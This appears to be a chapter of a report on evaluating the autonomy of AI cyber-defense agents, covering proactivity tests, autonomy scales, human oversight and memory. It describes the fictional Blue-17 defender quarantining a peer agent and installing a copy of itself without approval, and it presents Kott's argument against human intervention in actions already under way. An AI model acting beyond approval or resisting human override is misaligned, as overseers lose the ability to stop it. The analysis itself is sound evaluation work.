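*Autoreflection* (2026) objects that irregular timing doesn't prove that a person was involved. An agent may wake because another agent mentions it or because a program sends it an automatic message. Its owner's laptop may shut down, or the agent may decide not to post. The last possibility is a serious problem for anyone looking for initiative. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours but posts only when it finds something worth discussing, and the gaps between its five posts are 4, 4, 4 and 36 hours. Dividing the standard deviation (about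 13.9 hours) by the average gap (12 hours) gives a score of 1.15, which puts the agent in the human-influenced group even though no person influenced it. Irregular timing can therefore result from either a person's prompting or the agent's own judgement, although regular timing is still good evidence of a clock.

### Withholding all requests

An evaluator who controls the requests doesn't have to guess from the timing. The test has four steps:

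1. Choose a period longer than the software's longest known schedule. During it, block every request from people and other programs, but leave the software's ordinary sources of information connected.
2. Log each time the software wakes, what it checks and what it does. If it records decisions to leave something alone, keep those too.
3. Leave the environment quiet for the first part of the period, to see what the software does when nothing needs doing.
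4. Then change the environment at irregular times, and see whether the software's actions follow the changes that matter to its goal or only the clock.

The evaluator needs a rule for what counts as a request. Ferreira's definition of an instruction works well. An instruction comes from someone with authority over the software, tells the software to act, and calls for action now. The evaluator can leave in an alert reporting a strange login, because it is information, but must remove a message from the control centre ordering a scan. A policy that the owner set last month can also be left in, because it authorises action without calling for it now.

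The table shows what three kinds of security software would typically do.

| What the evaluator does | Scheduled scanner | Playbook | Defender with a standing goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the network quiet | Scans every night | Nothing | Keeps checking and rarely acts |
| Moves the software's clock forward six hours | Scans six hours earlier | No change | May check at different times, but acts for the same reasons |
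| Plants a harmless imitation of malware | Reports it after the next scan | Responds if an alert matches | Investigates and responds |
| Connects an unprotected server that sets off no alert | Scans it only if it is on the address list | Nothing | Notices the gap and deals with it or reports it |
| Repeats an alert during a security test announced in the staff calendar | No change | Responds as before | Recognises the test and holds back |

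The last two rows are the most informative. A quick response to malware is weak evidence of proactivity, because a scanner that runs every five minutes will also respond quickly. A clock or a simple trigger can't as easily explain software that acts without an alert, or that holds back when an alert would normally make it act. The evaluator has to make sure that the relevant information is available, because a defender that can't read the staff calendar can't recognise the situation being tested.

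Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six language models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, without giving them tasks. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, with memory that carried over between cycles and a way to message a human operator, who would reply but not write first. In seven of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project. One o3 agent read about ant colonies, invented a search algorithm based on "negative pheromones", wrote code it couldn't run, and found four bugs by reasoning through it. In four runs the agents experimented on their own thinking, and in the other seven they philosophised about their own nature.

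These agents clearly chose their own tasks, but they didn't start entirely on their own. A loop called the model again as soon as it finished each response, and the prompt included the instruction that it "must proactively choose what to explore". Without the loop, the model would have stopped after one response. The experiment shows what a model can do when a scaffold calls it and instructs it to take initiative, but a product without such a loop or prompt might do nothing.

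### Experiments on proactive assistants

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models judge when to offer help, using 143 tasks on a simulated phone. A language model plays the user, moving between apps and reacting to messages, while the assistant watches. While observing, the assistant can read information and then either wait or propose an action, which it carries out if the user accepts. For example, after seeing a half-finished shopping list and a message from a roommate who is out of soap, it might offer to add soap to the list.

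The best of seven models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, each succeeded in about 42 per cent of attempts. They were also inconsistent. Claude completed 60.8 per cent of the tasks at least once in four tries, but only 18.2 per cent all four times. The models differed widely in how often they spoke up:

| Model | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
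| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.8% | 78.2% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 67.1% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 37.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 3.0% |

GPT-5 made proposals more than twice as often as Claude but completed fewer tasks. Gemma made fairly few proposals, but their timing was poor. After about three-quarters of them, the simulated user gathered more information before deciding, which Nathani and colleagues interpret as a sign that the assistant had made the proposal too early.

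Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) used newer models and human judges in *HALO*. They wrote 400 everyday scenarios with the help of a language model, stopped each one at several points, and let the assistant look for evidence before it acted or did nothing. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models, and they could accept inaction when it was the right choice. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the most acceptable responses, at 72.88 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 69.75 per cent.

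Of the 3,575 responses that the annotators rejected, 61.2 per cent came too early or went too far. The two best models intervened least, doing nothing in about 30 per cent of cases. Gemini was right to do nothing in 22.75 per cent of its responses and wrong to do so in 7.38 per cent, so doing nothing accounted for nearly a third of its acceptable responses. Qwen3.8-27B was never wrong to do nothing, but it did nothing in only three of its 800 responses, and the annotators accepted just 55 per cent of the 800. Only one annotator judged each response, so small differences between models may not mean much.

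More reasoning doesn't always prevent needless help. *ProAgentBench* (2026) describes a model that saw a user with several browser tabs open. When it answered directly, it correctly judged that the user needed no help. When it reasoned step by step, it supposed that the user might have information overload and decided to step in. This is only one example, but a defender could similarly reason its way to seeing an incident where there is none.

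Unwanted help can also do damage that a success rate doesn't measure. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 combinations of models and scaffolds in simulated scenarios lasting seven to ten days. The agents had particular trouble postponing work that competed with what the user was doing, and skill at the tasks correlated only weakly with good timing (r = 0.31). In a separate study with 30 people, trust fell sharply if an assistant went further than the person wanted even once, including when the result was correct. Better behaviour afterwards didn't necessarily restore it. People often rejected help that competed with their current work, but accepted work done while they slept, even when it needed correcting.

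None of this evidence comes from security software, where a late response to malware does more harm than a late reminder about soap. The phone and HALO experiments also measure only whether a model makes good use of a chance to act, because the test program gives it a turn at each point. An evaluator still needs the withheld-request test to find out whether a product creates such chances for itself.

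### Agents that act only on command

Kott says an agent should have initiative, as do Wooldridge and Jennings, but Ferreira doesn't require it. Ferreira requires at least five things of an agent: standing commitments, perception of the situation, an assessment of what matters in it, a choice among permitted behaviours, and feedback that changes later behaviour. Software can have all five and still wait for a command every time. By this standard, Ferreira counts a coding agent that uses tools as an agent. A thermostat starts without a command but fails, because comparing a temperature with a setting isn't assessing what matters. A chatbot with no lasting memory or model of its user or task fails for a similar reason.

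A software investigator might do nothing until an analyst asks how an attacker got into the network, then work for six hours, following leads, dropping the ones that fail and saving what it learned for the next case. It fails Kott's requirement but can meet Ferreira's. Ferreira's requirement seems better for deciding whether to call it an agent, since the analyst made only one of the many decisions the investigation required. The theory comes without experiments, though, and evaluators could easily disagree about whether a product assesses what matters or just follows elaborate rules.

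For a buyer, the label may matter less than which row of the scale each activity belongs in. The investigator could do excellent work and still leave the network undefended at three in the morning, when no analyst is awake to prompt it.

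## Checking who controls the activity

A defender might detect malware without being asked, then wait for an analyst to approve its response. It starts its own activity, but the analyst controls part of it.

To check who controls an activity, an evaluator has to find the decisions in it and then find out who makes them. Observing that nobody intervenes isn't enough. Nobody intervenes while the nightly scanner runs, but its designers settled almost every step before they shipped it.

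### Autonomy from whom, and about what

Castelfranchi's idea that autonomy is a relation is easier to apply when written as a formula. *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (Sanchis, 2007) takes one from later work by Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone: X is autonomous from Y about goal B. For software, it helps to add the conditions under which this holds. For example, a defender may be free to isolate laptops without asking the security team, but only outside office hours, and it may need the team's approval to delete files at any time.

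Y can also be something that supplies what the agent needs. In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) count an agent as dependent if it needs others, or its environment, for a resource that its goal requires. For example, a defender that sends every suspicious file to a vendor's cloud service for classification depends on that service, even though the service doesn't give it commands. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that working in a group limits an agent's autonomy but can also increase it by giving the agent powers and resources.

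Y can also be an attacker. Besides autonomy from other agents, Castelfranchi discusses autonomy from stimuli, meaning that events in the environment alone don't determine what the agent does. This matters a great deal in security. If a playbook isolates a machine whenever a certain alert appears, an attacker who can forge the alert can control the playbook and disconnect machines, even though the playbook's owner never gave the attacker any authority.

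Sanchis proposes judging autonomy one attribute at a time. An attribute is a fairly simple ability, such as moving between computers or making copies. An agent is autonomous with regard to an attribute if it can choose nondeterministically among several policies for using it and can switch policy while running. Sanchis built an agent that travelled around a network of Linux machines, collected the names of the people logged in, and emailed the list to its user. It could hop to a random machine or follow a circular tour. One part of the program picked a policy by rule. A second part then chose at random whether to keep that policy, replace it with random hopping, or stop travelling, which ended the run. Sanchis counts this agent as autonomous with regard to movement but not perception, because it had only one way of perceiving.

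Asking about one ability at a time keeps an impressive ability from making the whole product seem autonomous. The requirement of randomness is harder to accept. Sanchis includes it to protect the agent from recurring forms of command, and argues that without it the agent would be a simple program. But an administrator who can't predict where the agent will go next can still delete it. An owner would also have little use for a defensive agent that sometimes stopped defending at random.

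Russell and Norvig's textbook uses "autonomy" in another sense. An agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning, so Y in the terms used above is the designer. A vacuum cleaner that learns where dirt tends to appear has more autonomy than one that follows a route its designer chose, even if their owner can switch both off.

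The two senses can give opposite answers. A spam filter that learns from each day's mail but must ask before deleting anything is fairly independent of its designer and entirely dependent on its user. A worm, which is malware that copies itself from machine to machine, may follow fixed code even though nobody, including its author, can call it back. A buyer who asks whether a product is "autonomous" usually wants to know how much it depends on the people who will run it, so it is best to answer that first and record its dependence on the designer separately.

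### Grading by function and by the user's role

Most attempts to grade autonomy descend from a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment from a distance, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions that a machine can take over, each to a different degree. For a defender, the four would be:

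- acquiring information, such as collecting logs and network traffic
- analysing it, such as judging whether a file is malware
- selecting a decision, such as whether to isolate the machine
- implementing the action, such as cutting the connection

The ten levels apply most naturally to the last two. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

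Checking who controls each activity gives a profile instead of a single grade. One product might collect and analyse everything itself but leave the response to an analyst. Another might wait for an analyst to declare a machine infected, then contain it without help. A vendor could describe both as "partly autonomous", but only the second can disconnect the payroll server by mistake.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades the whole system by what its user still has to do. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without the user's involvement. The paper keeps the model, the tools and the request the same at all five levels to show that autonomy is a design choice. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

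| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms and summarises pages on request | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and takes on some of the tasks | Edits the plan, does other tasks, takes over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks for preferences | Comments, pauses it and requests changes |
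| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supplies a password, approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the finished report | Reads the logs and can press an emergency off-switch |

The user here is whoever made the request, which can be another agent. A subagent may therefore work without any person involved and still need a lead agent's approval for each step.

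Level numbers from different scales don't match, so "level 3 autonomy" on a product sheet is no use without the name of the scale. Lassiter and Bent compare these roles with an older scale by Morris and colleagues, which names the AI's role instead of the user's. "Consultant" is level 2 on the older scale and level 3 on the newer one, and "collaborator" is the reverse. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) has another five levels and relates them to ranges on Sheridan and Verplank's original ten-level scale.

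Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure the level. An agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, advice in the round after, and so on until the agent passes. The least help the agent needs to pass determines its level.

This procedure doesn't fully fit the definition, because it partly measures competence. A product that never consults anyone and fails half its tasks would miss the threshold when working alone and receive a lower level, although its design gives the user no say. For a security product, it is safer to judge the level by the permissions and by what the software does when it needs approval, and to report its success rate separately.

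### Freedom to act and range of actions

An agent can have a lot of autonomy even if it can take very few actions. Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator, but which runs in the background all day unsupervised. It has more autonomy than an agent that can browse the web, run code and send email but stops for approval before each step.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) makes the same distinction. An agent's tools define its action space, the set of things it can do, while how somebody configures the system determines its autonomy. Stein's example is the coding agent Claude Code, which asks for permission by default but has a mode that skips the requests and leaves its tools unchanged.

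Stein measured the action space by collecting 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools came from 19,388 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, the main standard for connecting agents to outside software. A language model sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Fourteen people with advanced degrees each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's sorting 81 per cent of the time.

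Action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads over the 16 months, though they make up only 36 per cent of the published tools. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or a whole computer, grew from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads. Software development accounts for 67 per cent of the tools, but the number of servers that can make payments also grew, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

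These figures are rough. Download records existed for only 3,854 of the servers, and a download doesn't prove that any agent used the tool. Stein counts one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. The figures also exclude private tools inside companies.

Even perfect figures of this kind would not show who controls the activity, because a payment tool works the same way whether or not a person confirms each payment. The evaluator should therefore list what the software can do, and separately list which of those things it can do without a person's approval. The damage it could cause on its own depends on the second list, which can grow as soon as somebody changes a setting.

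### Blue-17's 28 seconds

The story of Blue-17, the fictional battlefield defender, has a timeline, so readers can look for the controller at each step. *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* presents the scenario as notional. The times illustrate only the order and flow of events, not the speed of any real hardware or software. Red-35 is the enemy malware. The last column of the table is an interpretation added to the original scenario.

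| Seconds | What happens | Who could have decided otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blue-17 starts watching network traffic and logs | The operator who installed it and gave it the task |
| 0.1 | Red-35 gets into the device unnoticed | Nobody on the defending side |
| 0.2 | Blue-17 detects suspicious activity and predicts a probable compromise | Blue-17, within the detection methods its designers chose |
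| 0.22 | It asks the command centre for instructions | The command centre, if messages get through |
| 3 | It has heard nothing, and asks its peers Blue-19 and Blue-23 | The command centre; the peers can only advise |
| 5 | The peers receive the request | The command centre; the peers can only advise |
| 10 | The waiting time runs out | Blue-17, and whoever set the waiting time |
| 12 | It diverts Red-35's communications into a decoy | Blue-17 alone |
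| 23 | A late reply arrives from Blue-23 with an invalid signature | Blue-17 alone; it could have asked for the message again |
| 28 | It quarantines or destroys Blue-23's code | Blue-17 alone |
| 28.3 | It installs a copy of itself in Blue-23's place | Blue-17, and the software on that device that checks its credentials |

The article classes Blue-17 as fully autonomous because no human intervenes at any point. It says a semi-autonomous version would contact the command centre and wait for instructions if its confidence in a detection was low or moderate. But Blue-17 also lacks confidence, contacts the command centre and waits. The main difference is that the enemy was disrupting communications. With a working link, the same code might have followed orders during those 28 seconds.

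A statement about autonomy therefore has to include the conditions under which it holds. An attacker can change those conditions by jamming the link, which prevents people from overruling the defender. The attacker may then try to provoke the defender into harming its own side, for example with a forged message.

Oddly, Blue-17 consults the command centre and two peers before choosing a mild, reversible response to one suspicious program, but consults nobody before removing another defender from another device. Five seconds pass between the invalid signature and the quarantine, and the timeline shows no second attempt to reach the command centre. On the ten-level scale, the first decision resembles level 6, where people have a limited time to object, and the second is at level 7 or higher, so a single grade for Blue-17 would hide the more dangerous second decision.

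The evaluator should also compare how long the software waits for approval with how long the staff take to answer. Blue-17 gives the command centre 2.78 seconds before turning to its peers, and stops waiting for anyone after 9.78 seconds. These times are invented, so they aren't evidence about a real AICA. But if a real product waits ten seconds and the analyst on duty needs two minutes, the request for approval is a formality, because whoever set the ten-second limit has already decided that the software will act without the analyst's answer.

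### How an agent can have a controller

The AICA report by Kott and colleagues requires the agent to function autonomously when necessary, without depending on an external controller. It also requires provisions for a human controller, remote or local, to observe, direct and modify what the agent does. Software can meet both requirements only if autonomy allows for human control.

The two requirements don't conflict, because an agent that can work without control can still accept it. Kott's condition is that the agent should not *rely* on an external source to control its activity. The report qualifies both requirements in a way that fits this reading, since the agent acts alone "when necessary" and the controller steps in when there is a need and circumstances permit. Luck and d'Inverno's all-or-nothing autonomy doesn't allow this arrangement, but relational autonomy does, because the agent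 can carry out a plan independently while its controller decides what the plan is for.

Two separate tests help check who controls the activity. The first is to cut the link to the controller and see whether the software keeps working. The second is to restore the link, send a change, and see whether the software applies it.

| | Obeys when the link works | Ignores the controller |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps working when the link fails** | AICA, as specified | A worm that its author can't recall |
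| **Stops when the link fails** | A remote-controlled tool | A faulty product |

On a test network, an evaluator can disconnect the management console, plant a harmless imitation of malware, and watch whether the defender detects it, chooses a response and carries it out. After reconnecting the console, the evaluator can forbid one of the defender's actions in the middle of a response and time how long the change takes to have an effect. The second test is worth repeating with an instruction from an unauthorized account, because Kott expects sophisticated malware to fake communications as well as block them, and an attacker could soon control a defender that obeyed every message on the link.

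Passing both tests doesn't show how much the controller leaves the software to decide. A controller who changes the defender's goals once a month leaves the software to make nearly all the decisions about how to respond. One who approves every action still leaves the software to propose them, which may take considerable judgement. If the controller also chooses each action, the software only carries out orders and fails Kott's condition, however well it does so.

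When the link comes back after an outage, the agent and the remote centre also need to know which of them is in charge. Kott asks for a clear protocol for handing responsibility back and forth between them, so that they don't interfere with each other. Without one, a remote analyst might restart a server that the agent has just taken offline to contain an infection.

### Whether people should step in

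Kott accepts that AICA might break the computer it defends, disable important software or delete important data, but argues against having a human supervisor who can intervene. Kott compares the supervisor to a passenger in a self-driving car when a pedestrian steps in front of it. The passenger could grab the wheel or leave the car's collision-avoidance routine to respond. Grabbing the wheel is likely to make things worse, because the passenger has driven less since buying the car and is probably less alert than the system. Kott thinks human intervention is even less likely to help in cyber defence. Cars were built for human drivers, whereas attacks on computers involve too much information, and happen too fast, for people to handle.

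Kott's alternative is for people to control the agent at a slower pace. Before deployment, designers set its goals, fill its knowledge base, choose its decision criteria and training data, and test its behaviour. Once it is running, supervisors watch what it does and, if they don't like it, change its goals, criteria or constraints, or give it more examples to learn from. They can do this without taking it offline, and the changes affect its next response, not the current one.

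The argument is strongest for events that last seconds. It also assumes that the agent is better than the person at the task, which a buyer of a new product doesn't yet know. And changing the agent's goals comes too late to prevent its first mistake. If a defender starts shutting down healthy servers one after another, its owner will want to stop it at the third, not adjust its criteria after the last. Kott partly allows for this, since in exceptional cases the agent may contact a human controller, switch to a fail-safe mode or destroy itself, but in each case the agent has to recognise that something is wrong.

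Mitchell and colleagues argue the opposite, that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They examined the benefits and risks of AI agents for values such as safety, privacy, security and accuracy, and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control. Several of their reasons apply to a defender. Errors can accumulate over a chain of actions. Individually harmless steps can combine to cause harm. People can set limits only on what they think of, and an agent that can create new processes may go beyond those limits. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit from full autonomy to offset these risks.

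Mitchell and colleagues' main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations. People then discovered the error by checking other warning systems. Mitchell and colleagues want reliable override systems so that a person can always overrule the software.

This disagreement is partly about words. Mitchell and colleagues use "fully autonomous" only for the top of their sliding scale, where a system can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. One level down is the multi-step agent, which decides which functions to use, when and how, from a set that people determine. An AICA that plans with a fixed repertoire of responses, under rules of engagement, belongs on that lower level, although its designers might call it fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues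 regard such semi-autonomous systems more favourably, as long as people keep some control.

The two sides still disagree about stopping an action in progress, and neither has experiments to settle the question. Kott relies on an analogy, and Mitchell and colleagues on a review of risks and a historical case. Their examples differ in how much time people had. Officers in 1980 could compare one warning system with another before anything irreversible happened, whereas a passenger has perhaps a second to avoid a pedestrian. This suggests deciding separately for each action whether people should have a veto. A veto makes sense if the action is hard to undo and waiting does little harm, but less sense if the action is easy to undo and an attack spreads while people deliberate. On that basis, Blue-17 was right to isolate Red-35 without an answer, but it should have tried harder to get one before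 replacing Blue-23.

### How long deployed agents work without people

Most evidence about control in everyday use comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions in Claude Code. The researchers timed each turn from when the agent started working until it finished, it asked a question or the user interrupted it.

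The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat, possibly because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

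The researchers acknowledge that the length of a turn is an imperfect measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work sooner and so appears less autonomous. Length also doesn't measure consequences. Everything Blue-17 does in the imaginary scenario, including removing a fellow defender, would fit inside a median turn.

How users supervise the agent is more informative. Claude Code asks for approval of each action unless the user turns this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned approval off in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have switched from checking every step in advance to watching for trouble. Some of the change may have other causes, such as experienced users attempting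 harder tasks.

The agent also gave up control by stopping itself, though nobody has shown that it did so at the right moments. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Of all the times it stopped itself, 35 per cent were to offer a choice between approaches and 11 per cent were to get approval for an action.

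Anthropic's business customers build their own agents on its models, and the researchers could see only single actions by these agents, not whole sessions. About 73 per cent of the actions appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. A person was involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. A language model made these judgements and wrongly classified some actions as involving a person, so the true shares of human involvement are probably lower. However, a customer's staff may have reviewed the results later, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

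Stein cites a survey of practitioners in which 68 per cent of those who had deployed agents restricted them, typically to ten steps at most before a person intervened. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, but that figure doesn't measure how long the agent works unsupervised.

These results partly support Mitchell and colleagues, because they show that people routinely and usefully overrule agents when they have minutes to do it. Programmers can also test code before they release it, which makes mistakes easy to catch. People supervising a network-defense agent during an attack have neither advantage, so a buyer can't assume that supervision that works for a coding agent will work for a defender. Anthropic's researchers conclude that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent exercises. The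 same defender may therefore need a new check when its vendor changes the default settings, or when the staff get used to it and stop reading its requests before approving them.

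## Examining stored knowledge, memory and learning

A defender that makes its own decisions may base them only on what its sensors report at that moment, or also on the knowledge it started with and a record of what it has since detected and done. The evaluator therefore has to find out what the software stores, whether this affects its actions, and whether it changes with experience.

The lists of criteria differ on how much knowledge, memory and learning an agent needs. Kott expects knowledge and memory "typically" and learning "in many cases", Guarino requires an internal model and learning, and Franklin and Graesser require none of these. Franklin and Graesser also mention an older category, the regulation agent (a thermostat, for example), which reacts to each input as it arrives and neither plans nor learns.

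Product descriptions often use "memory" for three different things. Knowledge is any stored information that the software uses, whoever supplied it. Memory is a record of what the software has perceived and done, and it must affect what the software does next. Learning is a lasting change in the software's knowledge or choices that results from experience. A virus scanner's list of known malware is knowledge but not memory, because the vendor supplies it. A firewall that tracks open connections has memory, but it doesn't learn if it treats the thousandth connection like the first. A spam filter that adjusts its word scores after each message learns, even if it deletes the messages.

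A world model is stored knowledge of the environment and of how actions change it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people now apply the term to many things, including learned simulators and video generators, and that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment. For example, a defender's model can leave out the colour of the vehicle.

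### Four data stores and five functions in the AICA design

Kott and colleagues give AICA four stores of data:

- The world model describes the agent, the system it defends and the known threats, in both normal and degraded conditions.
- The current state and history hold an estimate of how far the world is from what it should be, with a dated record of earlier states and of what the agent's actions achieved.
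- The world dynamics are patterns of how one state leads to another, including after the agent's own actions, with a level of confidence for each pattern.
- The goals are the rules that set the mission and its limits.

Designers can load the world model, the dynamics and the goals before the agent starts work, so these begin as knowledge. The history is memory. Five functions use the stores:

| Function | What it reads | What it updates |
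|---|---|---|
| Sensing and world state identification | Sensor data, compared with the world model, history and dynamics | World model, history and dynamics |
| Planning and action selection | The current state, the dynamics, a list of possible actions, the goals | Dynamics, by linking the chosen plan to the current state |
| Collaboration and negotiation | The agent's own knowledge, messages from other agents and people | Its record of what other agents can do |
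| Action execution | The chosen plan, the goals, the technical set-up | Dynamics, and a temporary note of what the sensors should watch |
| Learning | Feedback from the agent's actions, its own functioning and its environment | The stores, with new knowledge |

One of their examples shows how a cycle starts. Malware enters a vehicle's management system during maintenance, and the agent's sensors detect a connection from that system to the one that handles battlefield information. State identification compares the connection with the record of normal behaviour, classifies it as unusual, and marks both systems as possibly compromised.

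This triggers planning, which works as a search. One procedure lists the actions possible in the current state, and another predicts the states each could lead to. Repeating both produces a tree of possible futures. Action selection compares these futures with the goals, or takes one of the first plans found if the situation is urgent. Execution then carries out the plan and sets what the sensors monitor, so the next readings show whether the plan worked. If it didn't, planning revises it.

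Learning uses the record of the whole cycle. In the simplest version that Kott and colleagues sketch, the agent stores episodes, each a series of actions and observations with a score for the result. Suppose the agent has just taken actions 13 and 76, and its goal is a score of at least 0.75. It finds an earlier episode with actions 13, 76, 6 and 52 that scored 0.83, so it takes actions 6 and 52 next. Remembering and learning are almost the same here, because each new episode can change what the agent does later.

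In this 2019 design, Kott and colleagues present the contents of the stores as hypotheses. They also warn that large stores could make the agent easier for malware to detect, which raises the question of how much a defender would lose by storing less.

### What a defender loses by forgetting

In the vehicle example, the agent becomes more suspicious of the management system each time it sees another odd connection. A calculation with invented numbers shows why it has to remember the earlier ones. Suppose the chance that a machine is compromised is 1 per cent to begin with. An alert fires in 80 per cent of the periods in which a machine is compromised and in 5 per cent of normal periods. After one alert, Bayes' rule gives

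P(compromised | alert) = (0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14

The effect of further alerts is easier to follow using odds. The odds of compromise start at 1 to 99, and each independent alert multiplies them by 0.8/0.05 = 16.

| Alerts so far | Odds of compromise | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 16 to 99 | 14% |
| 2 | 256 to 99 | 72% |
| 3 | 4,096 to 99 | 98% |

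If the owner allows the defender to isolate a machine only when it is at least 90 per cent sure, a defender that remembers earlier alerts can act after the third. One that forgets each alert starts again from 1 per cent and never passes 14 per cent, so it never acts.

The owner could lower the threshold to 10 per cent, but then the defender would act on every alert. On a network of 10,000 machines, 100 of them compromised, it would isolate about 80 compromised machines and 495 healthy ones in the first period. A defender that waited for three alerts in a row would isolate about 51 compromised machines and one healthy one. Memory greatly reduces false alarms here, but the defender responds later and at first misses about half the compromised machines.

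One number per machine is enough memory, as long as the defender also lowers it after a period without an alert. With these figures, each such period multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, so two alerts followed by one period without an alert leave a probability of 35 per cent.

A single number isn't enough if the alerts have a common cause. If a nightly backup sets off the same false alarm each time it runs, the second and third alerts add no evidence, but the defender would still raise its estimate to 98 per cent and isolate a healthy machine. A fuller history, including what the machine was doing at each alert, could let the defender detect the pattern.

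Nayebi (2026) proves a general result of this kind in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. If two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite, confident predictions, software whose memory doesn't distinguish them must get at least one prediction wrong more often than necessary. In the alert example, the histories could be a first and a third alert, and the prediction could be whether a full inspection would find malware. The right answer is "no" after the first alert (86 per cent) and "yes" after the third (98 per cent).

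A forgetful defender that always answers "yes" does as well as possible after the third alert, but after the first it is right only 14 per cent of the time, when it could be right 86 per cent of the time. That is 84 per cent below the best possible result, or 42 per cent on average if the two histories are equally common. Always answering "no" is worse, and mixing the answers doesn't help. Nayebi's formula gives the same minimum loss of 42 per cent. The loss depends on the task. If one reading reveals everything relevant, as the temperature does for a thermostat, histories with the same latest reading need the same response, so the software loses nothing by forgetting.

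What the defender stores also matters. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticises existing agent memory systems for turning uncertain observations into firm conclusions. A defender that judged a machine 14 per cent likely to be compromised and saved the note "machine is clean" would have a memory, but it would have discarded evidence it should combine with the next alert.

### World models that nobody built in

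Guarino's other requirement, an internal model, is harder to check, because software may have one without any file or database that contains it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that agents don't need one, since the world is its own best model and an agent can simply look at it again. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this stops being true for agents that can achieve a wide enough range of goals with several steps. By giving such an agent many either-or goals and seeing which option it chooses, one can work out what it expects its actions to do. The error in each recovered probability is at most

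√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far its success rate may fall below the best possible. Suppose that restarting a service removes some malware 80 per cent of the time, and that an agent comes within 10 per cent of the best possible success rate. If the agent can handle goals of up to 11 steps, an observer can estimate the 80 per cent figure from its choices to within 19 percentage points. The margin falls to 6 points if it can handle goals of up to 101 steps.

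The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment and that the rules of that environment don't change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes the first assumption, but the second still fails when attackers keep changing their methods. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results, so Brooks is right about thermostats and probably about many simple defenders. If software plans long responses to many kinds of attack, the evaluator can treat its success at varied, unfamiliar tasks as evidence of a world model, even if the vendor can't point to one.

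### Weights, context, notes and retrieval

Many language-model agents keep notes in a file or database, in addition to the model's weights and context window. Retrieval searches these notes and copies some of them into the context window. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) describes a common design that selects entries by how recent, important and relevant they are.

| | Knowledge | Memory | Learning |
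|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Yes | No, unless the vendor trains the model on this product's own records | Finished before installation if the weights stay fixed |
| Context window | Yes, including instructions | Yes, until text drops out or the run ends | Only for the current run |
| Saved notes | Yes | Yes, if they record the agent's own experience and it uses them later | Yes, if they lastingly change what it does |
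| Retrieval | No, but it makes stored knowledge available | No, but saved notes have no effect without it or something similar | Only if experience changes what it selects |

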